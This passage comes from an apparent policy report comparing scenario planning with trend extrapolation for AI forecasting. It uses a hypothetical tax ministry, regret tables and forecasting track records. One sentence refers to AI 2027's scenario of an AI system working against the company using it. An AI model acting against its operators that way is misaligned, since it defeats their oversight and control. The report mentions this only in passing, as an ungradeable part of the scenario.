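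The other mistake is to forget that the right scenario may be missing. Suppose a court bans AI from tax work, and this had a likelihood of only 1% under slow progress and 2% under each of the other scenarios. The three scenarios together gave the ruling a chance of less than 2%, which is a warning that none of them may fit, but the new weights of 0.18, 0.59 and 0.24 would look ordinary. If the ministry had kept 10% for "none of these" and thought the ruling had a 30% chance there, that category would now have about two thirds of the weight, and it would be time to write a new scenario.

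### Should scenarios have probabilities at all?

Many scenario planners would object to calibrating scenarios at all. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Peter Schwartz, who carried on Wack's work at Shell, advised against assigning probabilities because managers would be tempted to take only the most likely scenario seriously. They would then be relying on a forecast again, which scenario planning was supposed to replace. The Government Office for Science places the likelihood of its five scenarios outside the scope of its report, and says that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty.

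In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a set of emissions scenarios without saying how likely they were. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers need to know the chance of serious warming. He argued that if experts did not estimate it, users with less knowledge would, and many would treat every scenario as equally likely.

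Weighting scenarios equally makes their probabilities depend on editorial decisions. Of the five UK scenarios, two have slow AI progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off, so equal weighting gives probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. When the Government Office for Science revised its first set, it moved the scenario that became Open Frontier from the middle of the capability scale to the bottom. Under equal weighting, that decision shifted 20 percentage points of probability to slow progress.

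Users also drop scenarios. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own planning and kept only the three with highly capable AI, reasoning that the strategic question for health was how to deploy advanced AI, not whether it would exist. It presented this as a choice of the most relevant scenarios. For a plan that would fail if progress stalled, dropping the two slow scenarios has the same effect as giving them a probability of zero, without anyone having to justify that estimate.

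Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the emissions scenarios, replied to Schneider that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observation, whereas the future of society happens once and depends on what people choose. They argued that experts' figures would therefore give a false impression of knowledge. Their warning about precision is fair, but planners who refuse to give figures still make judgements. A planner who writes up five of 210 candidate scenarios has already decided that the other 205 deserve less attention.

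Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), object that a set of merely plausible futures gives policymakers little help in deciding which to prepare for first. They want to keep the scenarios, which widen people's view, and attach to each a group of short-term questions that forecasters can answer with probabilities. As the answers come in, they indicate which scenario the world is approaching. This at least partly meets Schwartz's concern, because forecasters assign probabilities to events that someone can check and not to the scenarios themselves.

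Detail inflates people's estimates, so planners should not assign a probability to the full "Second signature" story. They can assign one to software being able to audit an ordinary company by 2033, because the alternatives are clear and their probabilities add up to 100%. If the experts disagree, the probability should be a range. Even a range of 25% to 60% is enough to rule out a plan that works only if the software never arrives.

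Whether officials will examine the penalties they sign is a different sort of uncertainty, because it depends partly on the ministry's own decisions. If planners gave a 50% chance that signatures would become a formality, managers might treat the outcome as beyond their control. It would be more useful to estimate the chance separately for two cases, one where the ministry gives officials two hours per case file and one where it gives them five minutes.

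## How scenarios and extrapolations have performed

The tax ministry has used a trend line to estimate when its audit software will arrive, and scenarios to consider how the software might affect its staff. When the two methods support different decisions, it would help to know which has been right more often. People have used both for more than sixty years, but few have checked the results against what happened, and most of those who did checked only one method.

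### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of scenarios and extrapolations uses the same quantity and date for both, and only the information people had at the time. Suppose a ministry's extrapolation gives 17,400 staff in 2040, its scenarios range from 8,000 to 21,000, and the actual number is 12,000. The extrapolation is off by 5,400, while the scenarios' range includes the outcome. This is a poor reason to prefer the scenarios, because such a wide range would include almost any plausible number.

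Statisticians evaluate forecast ranges with an interval score, which adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range, and lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 2030 to 2036 for the arrival of audit software, and another gives 2028 to 2045. If it arrives in 2033, they score 6 and 17, so the narrower range scores better. If it arrives in 2038, the first expert scores 6 + 20 × 2 = 46 and the second still scores 17.

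Scenario planners seldom attach a probability to their range, so this score does not strictly apply to them. We can still check whether the outcome fell within the range, and whether an extrapolation made on the same day would have had a narrower error range that also included the outcome.

Many scenario sets deliberately leave out new government policy, so an outcome outside their range may be due to a later policy rather than a mistake by the planners. Famous successes don't show how often scenarios succeed, because planners still tell the story of Shell and the oil shock, but hardly anyone has counted the corporate scenarios of the 1970s that prepared managers for something that never happened.

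### Solar power and the models that missed it

Energy offers the best direct test of scenarios, because modellers published thousands of them and the actual costs are on record. Many come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Governments use these models to judge what climate policy would cost.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) looked at nine modelling teams' 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The table converts the yearly rates of decline into costs for 2020.

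| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Limit that no projection reached | 6% | 54 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

The range of the 2,905 scenarios did not come close to including the actual outcome. The scenarios were less varied than their number suggested, because the teams shared some assumptions. In these models, building more solar panels makes them cheaper, and cheaper panels lead the model to build more. To stop the model from covering the world in panels within a few years, modellers limit how fast solar can grow and often set a floor below which its cost can't fall. Both constraints push the results towards expensive and scarce solar power. Actual costs fell below several of these floors.

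Extrapolation did much better. Way and colleagues report that a forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010 and based on Wright's law, was far more accurate than any projection of the time from the models or the International Energy Agency. They also tested a version of the law with error ranges, using only the data available in earlier years to forecast later costs. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The method did worse on electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, because their record was short and volatile, though its ranges for them were suitably wide.

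These tests gave the formula some advantage because it used the number of panels and turbines that were actually built, whereas the models had to project those numbers and projected them too low. The 2010 forecast is cleaner evidence, but it is only one forecast.

The modellers could also object that they never meant their projections as forecasts. Way and colleagues accept this, but reply that using them as forecasts would have been a bad idea even for a world with strong climate policy. The objection has some force for a single scenario but much less for a whole set, because a set of scenarios is supposed to include what happens.

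Extrapolation also works well for a select group of technologies with long, steady trends, but most technologies do not get steadily cheaper. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, nuclear power has become more expensive, and fifty years of commercial use have not made carbon capture and storage cheaper. The models did better on fossil fuels than on solar. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the past costs of 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best. AI's task horizon has a steep trend but only a few years of data, which makes it more like electrolysers than solar panels.

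*Clean technology cost projections*, published in October 2025, notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

### Asking experts or extending the line

Planners often have to ask experts for a range and a middle value, which is called expert elicitation. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) found six energy technologies with both elicited forecasts and cost records. They also extrapolated costs from the same past years, using either time or total production, and compared both sets of forecasts with costs in 2019.

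The extrapolations' ranges (5th to 95th percentile) contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The extrapolations' middle values were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from an Italian climate research centre. But both approaches were too pessimistic. Their middle values for 2019 were higher than the true cost in five of the six cases, probably because new policies and growing markets changed the whole energy sector. Averaging the experts' forecasts with the extrapolations would therefore not have corrected the error.

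Meng and her colleagues caution against concluding that extrapolation beats experts everywhere. They studied only six technologies and looked no more than ten years ahead, and some of the experts' ranges did contain the outcome. The six cases are also not fully independent, since the same wave of public support affected most of them at once.

The experts' main fault was overconfidence. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that outcomes fall outside experts' stated ranges too often. Experts' ranges for 2030 costs were generally narrower than those from extrapolation, so they may well prove too narrow again.

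Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 paper, describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to differ from the last. The researchers then look up how fast technologies of that type have usually become cheaper. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, the method's cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%, though overlap is a lenient standard because a very wide range overlaps with almost anything. The approach still suits the tax ministry, whose inspectors have no special insight into when AI will be able to audit a company but know how many documents an audit involves, how often two audits resemble each other, and which steps need a visit to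 a warehouse.

### Emissions scenarios after twenty years

The six main scenarios in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), the set that Stephen Schneider criticised, can now be compared with two decades of actual emissions. The table adds two simple extrapolations from emissions of about 6.9 billion tonnes of carbon in 2000. One continues the 1990s growth rate of roughly 1.2% a year, and the other continues the growth rate since 1970 of roughly 1.8% a year.

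| Carbon from fossil fuels and industry, billion tonnes a year | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Six main scenarios | 8.0 to 9.7 | 9.0 to 12.1 |
| Growth of the 1990s continued | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Growth since 1970 continued | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| Actual, rounded | 9.1 | 9.5, after about 10 in 2019 |

The outcome fell within the scenarios' range in both 2010 and 2020, even though 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. The extrapolation from the 1990s was too low in both years, mainly because it missed China's boom in heavy industry. The extrapolation from the longer trend was also wrong in 2010 but came close in 2020. Someone choosing between the two trends in 2000 would have had no strong reason to prefer the longer one, which turned out better.

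This success is less impressive than it looks because the test has covered only the first fifth of the period, which is the easiest to project. The scenarios range from about 4 to 30 billion tonnes in 2100, but they had hardly begun to diverge by 2020. They also excluded new climate policy by design, and countries have since adopted some.

In *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range of global scenarios* (2020), Jiesper Strandsbjerg Pedersen and colleagues compared several generations of emissions scenarios with actual emissions. They found that emissions had followed the middle of the ranges for three decades. After emissions grew unusually fast between 2000 and 2004, some researchers had warned that the world had overtaken even the most fossil-heavy scenarios. Pedersen and colleagues found that earlier critics had mistaken short spells of fast or slow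 growth for a change of course. They also found that rich countries' emissions were near the low end of the scenarios, while those of other countries were in the middle or near the high end. The global total could therefore fall within the range even though few scenarios divided emissions correctly between the two groups.

The same caution applies to the tax ministry's scenarios. A forecast of total staff can be right because it overestimates clerks and underestimates inspectors by the same number, but a ministry that relied on it could still have too few inspectors to complete its audits. Models like those that missed the sharp fall in solar costs could still forecast emissions up to 2020 reasonably well, partly because solar then supplied only about 3% of the world's electricity. If solar keeps growing, the same error about its cost will have a larger effect on emissions forecasts.

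A range of scenarios that includes the actual outcome can still mislead people who use only one end of it. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that many studies treated the highest pathway in a later set of scenarios as the likely result of doing nothing. That pathway assumed coal use would grow about fivefold by 2100. It belonged in the set as an extreme case, but researchers who took it for a forecast overestimated the likely damage.

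### Long lists of future inventions

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel assess the list for his paper *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), and the panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely. If "very likely" meant a 90% chance, about 90 of them should have been right.

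Two of the best-known scenario writers of the century got about 80% of their predictions about computers and communications right, but less than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to decades of steady improvement in the cost and performance of computer parts, which made predictions based on that trend come true even when nobody knew which device would result. The two writers therefore did best where they were in effect extrapolating.

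*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) reaches a similar view from later predictions. It rates the technology forecasts of MIT's *Technology Review* as poor and suggests that the magazine paid too much attention to scientific advances. It proposes instead watching electronic components that are already improving quickly and asking what they will soon make affordable.

Studies with larger samples also favour trends, though not on every measure. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, but that experts produced the largest share of predictions that eventually came true. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better for predicting when. The ministry could sensibly divide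 the work the same way, asking its inspectors which parts of an audit AI might take over and using the trend line to estimate a range of dates.

Fye and colleagues also found forecasts for the near future more accurate than those for the distant future. Mullins compared 423 long-range forecasts and found no such difference between those for ten years ahead, 11 to 20 years, and more than 20. The findings may be compatible, because accuracy could drop in the first few years and then level off. People who forecast thirty years ahead may also choose slower-moving subjects. In Mullins's comparison, forecasts based on trends beat those based on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. All of the methods at least beat an uninformed guess.

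In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed predictions from the 1990s about what armed forces would have by 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Predictions about gathering and processing information were more accurate than predictions about physical effects, such as new weapons. This agrees with Albright's result. The military forecasters' higher ratings are hard to compare with Kahn and Wiener's lower ones because the judges, standards and statements all differed.

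Vague wording makes that problem worse. Kahn and Wiener's list included home video recorders, whose arrival is easy to check. It also included more mechanised housekeeping, which a strict judge might reserve for robots and a lenient one might grant to the microwave oven. Suppose a judge finds 40 of 100 predictions clearly right, 30 clearly wrong and 30 ambiguous. The success rate is 40% if the ambiguous ones count as wrong, 70% if they count as right and 57% if they are dropped. Such gaps can easily exceed the difference between two forecasting methods. Fye and colleagues found that predictions in government documents needed more interpretation than others, so ministry planners may need to word theirs more precisely.

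### AI forecasts that resolved too low

Forecasts of AI progress have had less time to resolve, and several of the best-known ones underestimated that progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI test scores for June 2022. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, but it solved 50%. They predicted 57% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and the result was 67.5%. However, they overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

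The 2022 tournament of AI specialists and superforecasters had a similar result. In its 2025 follow-up on near-term accuracy, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that level in July 2025. On this question, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the specialists' about 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that an answer of 50% would have earned. Both groups also gave low chances to the results AI achieved on three other tests.

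A single surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they were related, because the methods that improved AI's mathematics also improved its other scores. The forecasters also overestimated progress on some climate technologies, such as hydrogen made with clean electricity. Those who were more accurate about the near term disagreed about AI's long-term risk, so the results do not settle which group to believe about 2100.

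Forecasters have since done better on test scores. In a survey that the website AI Digest ran at the start of 2025, participants slightly overestimated how well AI would do on several tests by the end of the year. But they predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Shifting every forecast earlier to correct for past pessimism would have made the test score forecasts less accurate and the revenue forecasts more accurate.

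Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved a lot, and none can be scored until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes. Sarma and colleagues point out that between two surveys a year apart, the date by which AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved 13 years earlier, and their date for the automation of all jobs moved 48 years earlier. Someone who repeatedly revises a forecast in one direction was probably wrong to begin with, since a good forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier. The newest date may also be wrong, because people can overreact to a run of good news.

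### Grading two stories about AI

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story from 2021, has held up better than most expert surveys from that time. Jonny Spicer graded its checkable claims for 2022 to 2024 on LessWrong in 2025 and found more than half of them completely correct. Kokotajlo foresaw training runs that cost $100 million, US limits on AI chip exports, and models that do better when they reason in steps. He expected AI to master Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so well before then, with Meta's Cicero ranking among the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022. He also wrongly expected the internet to break up into ideological territories, each with its own AI censorship.

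Getting more than half right is impressive for a story that wasn't presented as a forecast. But people graded it partly because it was famous, and it became famous partly because it was right, so its record is weaker evidence of how far to trust the next story. Nobody has graded most of the other accounts of 2026 that people wrote in 2021.

The AI Futures Project has graded the first year of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In early 2026 it concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, covering about eight months of the story in a year, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. It later put the pace nearer to 75%.

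The table stretches the story's timetable from its publication in April 2025.

| Event in the story | Original date | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Late 2027 | March 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | Late 2028 | May 2029 |

The first row is a fair use of the grading if progress keeps to the same pace. The second is much shakier, because in the months before superintelligence the scenario relies on AI speeding up AI research, which the 2025 figures could hardly measure. A pace of 65% or 75% is also well within the fivefold margin that the AI Futures Project allowed for the events of 2027, so it barely tests that part of the scenario.

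The grading tests the part of the scenario that relied on past trends. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on these measures than occurred, which counts against its figures but provides almost no evidence about whether a company would keep using a system that was working against it. Simulation games shaped that part of the story, and it can't be graded unless something similar happens. The grading is also a self-assessment, which calls for some caution, although its finding that the predictions were too fast was unfavorable to the people who made them.

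### A trend line one year on

METR's first study of task horizons, in March 2025, allows a cleaner test of extrapolation. The newest model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a task horizon of about an hour, and task horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend by a year gives about 3.3 hours for February 2026. METR also noted that task horizons had been doubling faster since 2024, closer to every four months, and extending that trend gives about 8 hours. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours for that month.

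Both lines were too low, even the one that allowed for faster growth, but the errors were of ordinary size. For six years of data and shocks as large as those of other fast-moving technologies, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of about a factor of three after one year. The slow line was too low by a factor of 3.6, or about 1.2 standard errors, and the fast line by a factor of 1.5. Under the stricter assumptions that reduce the 12 hours to just over five, the result lies between the two lines, although those assumptions might also have lowered the starting point.

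The scenarios the OECD published in the same month are the closest alternative to this line. AI had already passed the four-hour task horizon in the lowest scenario, but the higher ones covered much faster progress, so actual progress was still within the range. The slow trend line was also wrong, but it had projected a horizon of 3.3 hours for 2026 and about three months' work for mid-2030. The OECD could have seen from it that the lowest scenario required AI progress to stall almost at once.

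### How the UK's scenarios aged

GO-Science quickly prepared the UK's first AI scenarios, five accounts of 2030, for an AI summit in November 2023. It warned at the time that some aspects might soon become dated. The set was published in April 2025, and a rewritten set replaced it only 14 months later, in June 2026.

The lowest scenario, *AI Disappoints*, became outdated fastest. In its version of 2030, AI struggles with tasks that need several steps of reasoning and with high-quality video, and usually needs close human supervision. Disappointed investors have turned to fusion energy and quantum computing. By 2026 the Government Office for Science was describing AI systems that work with considerable autonomy and surpass experts in some fields. Spending by the largest technology companies had more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

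The investors could still lose interest before 2030, and companies could still find AI too awkward to use. Those parts of the scenario remain possible because funding and enthusiasm can fall as quickly as they rose. But barring a catastrophe or a ban, engineers will still know how to build the systems they have already built, so once the best AI has passed the level of capability a scenario describes, that scenario can't come true as written.

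*Slow Burn*, which replaced it, has the same capability score of 1 out of 5. Its AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in software and cybersecurity, and needs people to step in only intermittently. The office sets its scale relative to the AI available at the time, so a 1 now means more advanced AI than it did in the earlier scenario, and well beyond that of 2026.

A reader who compared only the scores of the two sets of scenarios could easily get the direction of change wrong. The capability score fell from 3 in *AI 'Wild West'* to 1 in its successor, *Open Frontier*, although the AI in *Open Frontier* is more capable. The score for use fell from 2 in *AI Disappoints* to 1 in *Slow Burn*, although people use AI widely in *Slow Burn*. The new report is also inconsistent about the access score for *Slow Burn*, which is 2 in the annex and 3 in the scenario itself.

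Some of the revision responded to evidence, and some of it was editing that the office could have done in 2023.

| Change in the 2026 set | Main cause |
|---|---|
| The lowest capability level rises far above that of *AI Disappoints* | Evidence: AI had already passed much of the old level |
| The lowest level of adoption now means widespread use | Evidence: use had grown quickly |
| *Open Frontier* moves from continued progress to a slowdown | Mostly editing: the office wanted it to show a slowdown |
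| Widespread job losses now require high adoption, with a score of 5 instead of 3 | Editing: the old combination was hard to believe |
| Safety in the most advanced scenario falls from 4 to 1 | Editing: the office merged two scenarios |
| *Augmented Growth* joins the set | Editing: reviewers of the balance between risks and benefits would find the old set gloomy |
| Job losses become a separate uncertainty | Editing: peer reviewers had commented on the method |

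The annex attributes the fall in the safety score to the merging of two scenarios. *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* had a safety score of 4, *Unpredictable Advanced AI* had a 1, and the combined scenario took the lower score. This fall is the easiest change to misread as a sign that the government had become much more worried about dangerous AI, although it may have.

The first set was also right about the spread of AI from authoritarian states, which no extrapolation of capability would have suggested. In *AI 'Wild West'*, people around the world use these states' competitively priced AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors, and China has since become the leader in open-weight models. The set's expectation that a few large companies would dominate frontier AI for several years also proved correct.

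Other passages would make a full grading difficult. One turning point GO-Science imagined for 2025 was a major architectural breakthrough that calmed fears of a slowdown. AI did improve a great deal that year, largely because companies trained models to reason through a problem before answering. Some judges would count that as the breakthrough, but others would object that the architecture had hardly changed.

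The tax ministry can make its scenarios easier to grade by defining its scale in 2026 and keeping the definitions when the scenarios change. For example, level 1 could mean that software gets 50% of closed audits right, and level 5 that it gets 95%. In 2030 the ministry might then have to report that even its slowest scenario starts at level 3. That would look odd on a chart, but readers could see how far the technology had advanced and how much of the revision came from the ministry's editing.

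## Testing plans against scenarios and deciding when to revise them

The tax ministry has to settle its 2027 budget long before anyone knows which of its scenarios was most accurate. Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, describe scenarios as wind tunnels for a strategy. Engineers test the same model aircraft in different winds to see when it becomes unstable, and planners can likewise test the same plan against different scenarios.

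### Scoring three options

The ministry starts by listing its options, including doing nothing for now. Heavy early preparation means spending most of its modernisation budget on audit software, retraining and a new appeals system from 2027. Waiting means carrying on as before and reconsidering in 2032. Staged preparation means starting with steps that are cheap or take a long time, such as the trial on closed cases and the contract clause that reserves simple audits for trainees. The ministry then commits the rest of the money only when a signpost it named in advance appears.

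The planners then score each option from 0 to 10 in three futures, which follow the Government Office for Science's three paths for AI progress. The invented scores below measure how well the ministry could still collect tax and examine penalties in 2040, after allowing for what it spent. The number in brackets is the option's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best score any option achieves in the same future.

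| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy early preparation | 4 (5) | 7 (0) | 7 (0) | 5 |
| Waiting | 9 (0) | 5 (2) | 0 (7) | 7 |
| Staged preparation | 7 (2) | 7 (0) | 5 (2) | 2 |

Heavy preparation scores only 4 under slow progress because the ministry pays for software that never does the work. Waiting scores 0 in a take-off because AI-written appeals overwhelm the ministry before it can respond. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. By that rule, the ministry should choose staged preparation, although it is not the sole best option in any of the three futures.

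Next, the planners look for the conditions under which each plan fails. Staged preparation scores 5 in a take-off only if its trigger is reached in time. A trigger is the reading of a signpost at which the ministry has agreed to act or reconsider. If it is reached too late, the score drops to 1 and the plan's largest regret rises to 6. Heavy preparation then ranks first, because its largest regret is 5. This change in ranking happens whenever staged preparation's take-off score falls below 2, so the planners should spend more time debating that score than whether waiting deserves an 8 or a 9 under slow progress.

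They can also revise the plan. Suppose the ministry negotiates its software contracts in 2027 but orders nothing until the trigger. The legal work lowers the plan's score by one point under slow progress. In a take-off, the ministry can now order within weeks, so the plan scores 4 even if the trigger comes late. The revised plan scores 6, 7 and 4, and its largest regret is 3. It is slightly worse than the original plan if the trigger works and much better if it doesn't.

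The Government Office for Science notes that the real future could move from one of its scenarios into another, so plans could also be tested against such a shift. If AI progress is slow until 2031 and then accelerates sharply, a ministry that dissolved its trial team in 2030 to save money would have nobody to monitor the signpost.

### What the regret rule leaves out

The rule ignores probabilities. With weights of 30% for slow progress, 50% for continued progress and 20% for a take-off, staged preparation averages 6.6, heavy preparation 6.1 and waiting 5.2. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, waiting does slightly better than staged preparation, averaging 6.9 to 6.8. Staged preparation beats heavy preparation on average whenever slow progress is more than two thirds as likely as a take-off. A ministry can often judge whether a threshold like this is met, even if its experts can't agree on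 exact probabilities.

Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose someone proposes handing all audits to an AI company at once, which scores 1, 2 and 10. Its largest regret is 8, so the ministry would reject it. But it raises the best take-off score from 7 to 10. Staged preparation's largest regret then rises from 2 to 5, equal to heavy preparation's. Planners should therefore remove unacceptable options before they calculate regrets.

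The scale of the scores matters too. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that preparing too little for AGI would do more harm than preparing too much, but they object that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any precautionary spending. In a regret table this happens when one column contains a score so large, such as −1,000, that the other columns can't affect the choice. They also point out that the harms of over-preparing, such as neglected present problems and unpursued innovations, are diffuse and easy to underrate. The 4 for heavy preparation under slow progress therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the 0 for waiting in a take-off.

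### Searching thousands of futures for failures

A set of three scenarios can easily miss the combination of circumstances that would ruin a plan. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed a method of searching for such combinations, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND book on long-term policy. Analysts write a computer model that links the plan and the uncertain factors to the results that matter. They run the plan through thousands of combinations of those factors and mark the futures in which it misses a stated standard. A search program then looks for conditions that the failures have in common. The analysts revise the plan to cope with those conditions and run it again.

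Suppose the ministry tests staged preparation in 10,000 computed futures, and the plan fails in 1,800 of them, meaning that officials leave more than a tenth of penalties unexamined. The search finds 2,000 futures in which audit software arrives before 2031 and appeals triple. The plan fails in 1,500 of these, which is 75% of the futures that meet both conditions and 83% of all failures. The planners can now write up this combination as a scenario, which they found by looking for the plan's weakness rather than by choosing axes.

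The analysts chose the futures to cover the range of possibilities, not in proportion to their likelihood, so the 1,800 failures do not imply an 18% chance of failure. Probabilities are considered last, when deciding whether to add protection. Suppose a protection gains 4 points in futures where the software arrives early and appeals triple, and loses 1 point in all others. It produces a net gain on average if the probability of those futures exceeds 20%, so two experts who put that probability at 30% and 60% should both choose it.

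Analysts can use the method when people disagree about the numbers, and they can run rival models side by side. But the people who have to accept the result must first agree that the models include the ways the plan could fail. Water planners have long records of river flow and well-tested equations for reservoirs. Nobody has a comparable model that connects AI capability to tax appeals. People who disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development disagree about the equations, so varying the numbers in one model can't represent both views. And if the ministry's model had assumed a fixed number of appeals a year, 10,000 runs would not have shown the surge in appeals that one player produced in an afternoon's game.

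### Starting from the plan's assumptions

Assumption-based planning does not require a model. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army, and Dewar described it in a 2002 book. Planners list what an existing plan takes for granted. They keep the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning they could fail within the planning horizon. They choose a signpost for each of these, along with a shaping action to make the assumption more likely to hold and a hedging action to prepare for its failure.

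| The ministry assumes that | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees can learn on simple audits | Trainees' share of simple audits falls below 30% | Reserve cases for them in the 2028 contract | Prepare closed cases as exercises |
| An official has time to examine each appeal | Appeals rise by half within a year | Ask parliament for a filing fee | Train a reserve of officials in other departments |
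| It can change software supplier | Only one bidder can import its records | Require an open data format | Keep the old system in working order |

A small team can fill in such a table within a few days, but noticing the assumptions is difficult. For example, the whole appeals system depends on an appeal taking an accountant an afternoon to write, but no one put this in the plan because it had always been true. Outsiders, or people playing hostile roles, are more likely to spot it.

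Deciding which assumptions are vulnerable is also harder for AI than it was for the army, because experts disagree about what could happen by 2040. If the ministry counts an assumption as vulnerable whenever a credible expert thinks AI could make it false, the list will include nearly every assumption about office work and will not help set priorities. The ministry can shorten the list by keeping only the assumptions whose failure it could not repair within a year.

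### Pathways and the limits of each measure

Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and three colleagues published a method for adaptive pathways in 2013, intended for decisions such as flood protection. For each measure, planners work out the conditions beyond which it no longer meets its goal. A dike, for example, might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre. Planners then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions would be reached. They draw the measures as lines on a metro-style map, with stations where they can switch to another measure before the current one stops meeting its goal.

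The ministry could draw such a map for appeals. Suppose it receives 60,000 a year at the start of 2027.

| Measure | Appeals a year it can handle | Limit reached if appeals grow by 20% a year | Limit reached if appeals double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's procedure | 100,000 | Late 2029 | Autumn 2027 |
| Software that sorts appeals for officials | 300,000 | Late 2035 | Spring 2029 |
| A new law on appeals | 1 million | Mid-2042 | Early 2031 |

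If the law takes three years to pass, the ministry has to start on it by late 2032 in the slower case. In the faster case, it should have started in spring 2026. The map gives a starting date for each measure, which the regret table could not.

Adaptive pathways need an indicator that changes gradually and a known limit for each measure. Sea level nearly meets both conditions, since tide gauges have long records and engineers know how high a dike is. The best-known indicator of AI progress, METR's task horizon, becomes unreliable above 16 hours, and one new model could move it a long way in a month. The limits are also uncertain. No tax office has processed a million appeals under a law written for AI, so the figure in the last row is a guess. The ministry can still use the method for quantities it counts itself, such as appeals, but building a pathway on AI capability alone would be unwise.

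### Choosing signposts

*Scenario planning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the method's value comes from early indicators, because well-chosen ones let people recognise which scenario they are in and act quickly. Such an indicator must differ between scenarios early enough for people to act on it.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for AI policy: AI systems becoming able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. In either case, they write, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI is still far off.

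The software trigger is close. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, and if METR's trend lines continue from the 12-hour task horizon of February 2026, AI will complete 80-hour tasks with a 50% success rate between October 2026 and July 2027. But METR can't yet measure such long tasks reliably, so AI could meet the trigger without anyone being able to show it. Planners also need to specify whether "can complete" means half the time or nearly always, since the date would be later at METR's 80% standard.

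The research trigger depends on whether people count tasks or time. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research tasks a month. AI does 80 short ones, and people do the other 20, which account for 60% of the time skilled workers would need to do all 100. AI has then automated 80% of the research by number of tasks but 40% by time, and only the first figure passes the threshold.

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers but warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to remain challenging for years, but no single one of these events changed policy dramatically. They think this suggests that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

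The same history can support stricter commitments, because an organisation that has promised nothing can always find a reason to dismiss the latest threshold. The ministry could commit itself to a procedure instead of a fixed response. For instance, if appeals rose by half within a year, four named officials would meet within 30 days, and the ministry would order the sorting software unless they voted against it. The officials could still respond to circumstances, but they would have to decide explicitly not to act.

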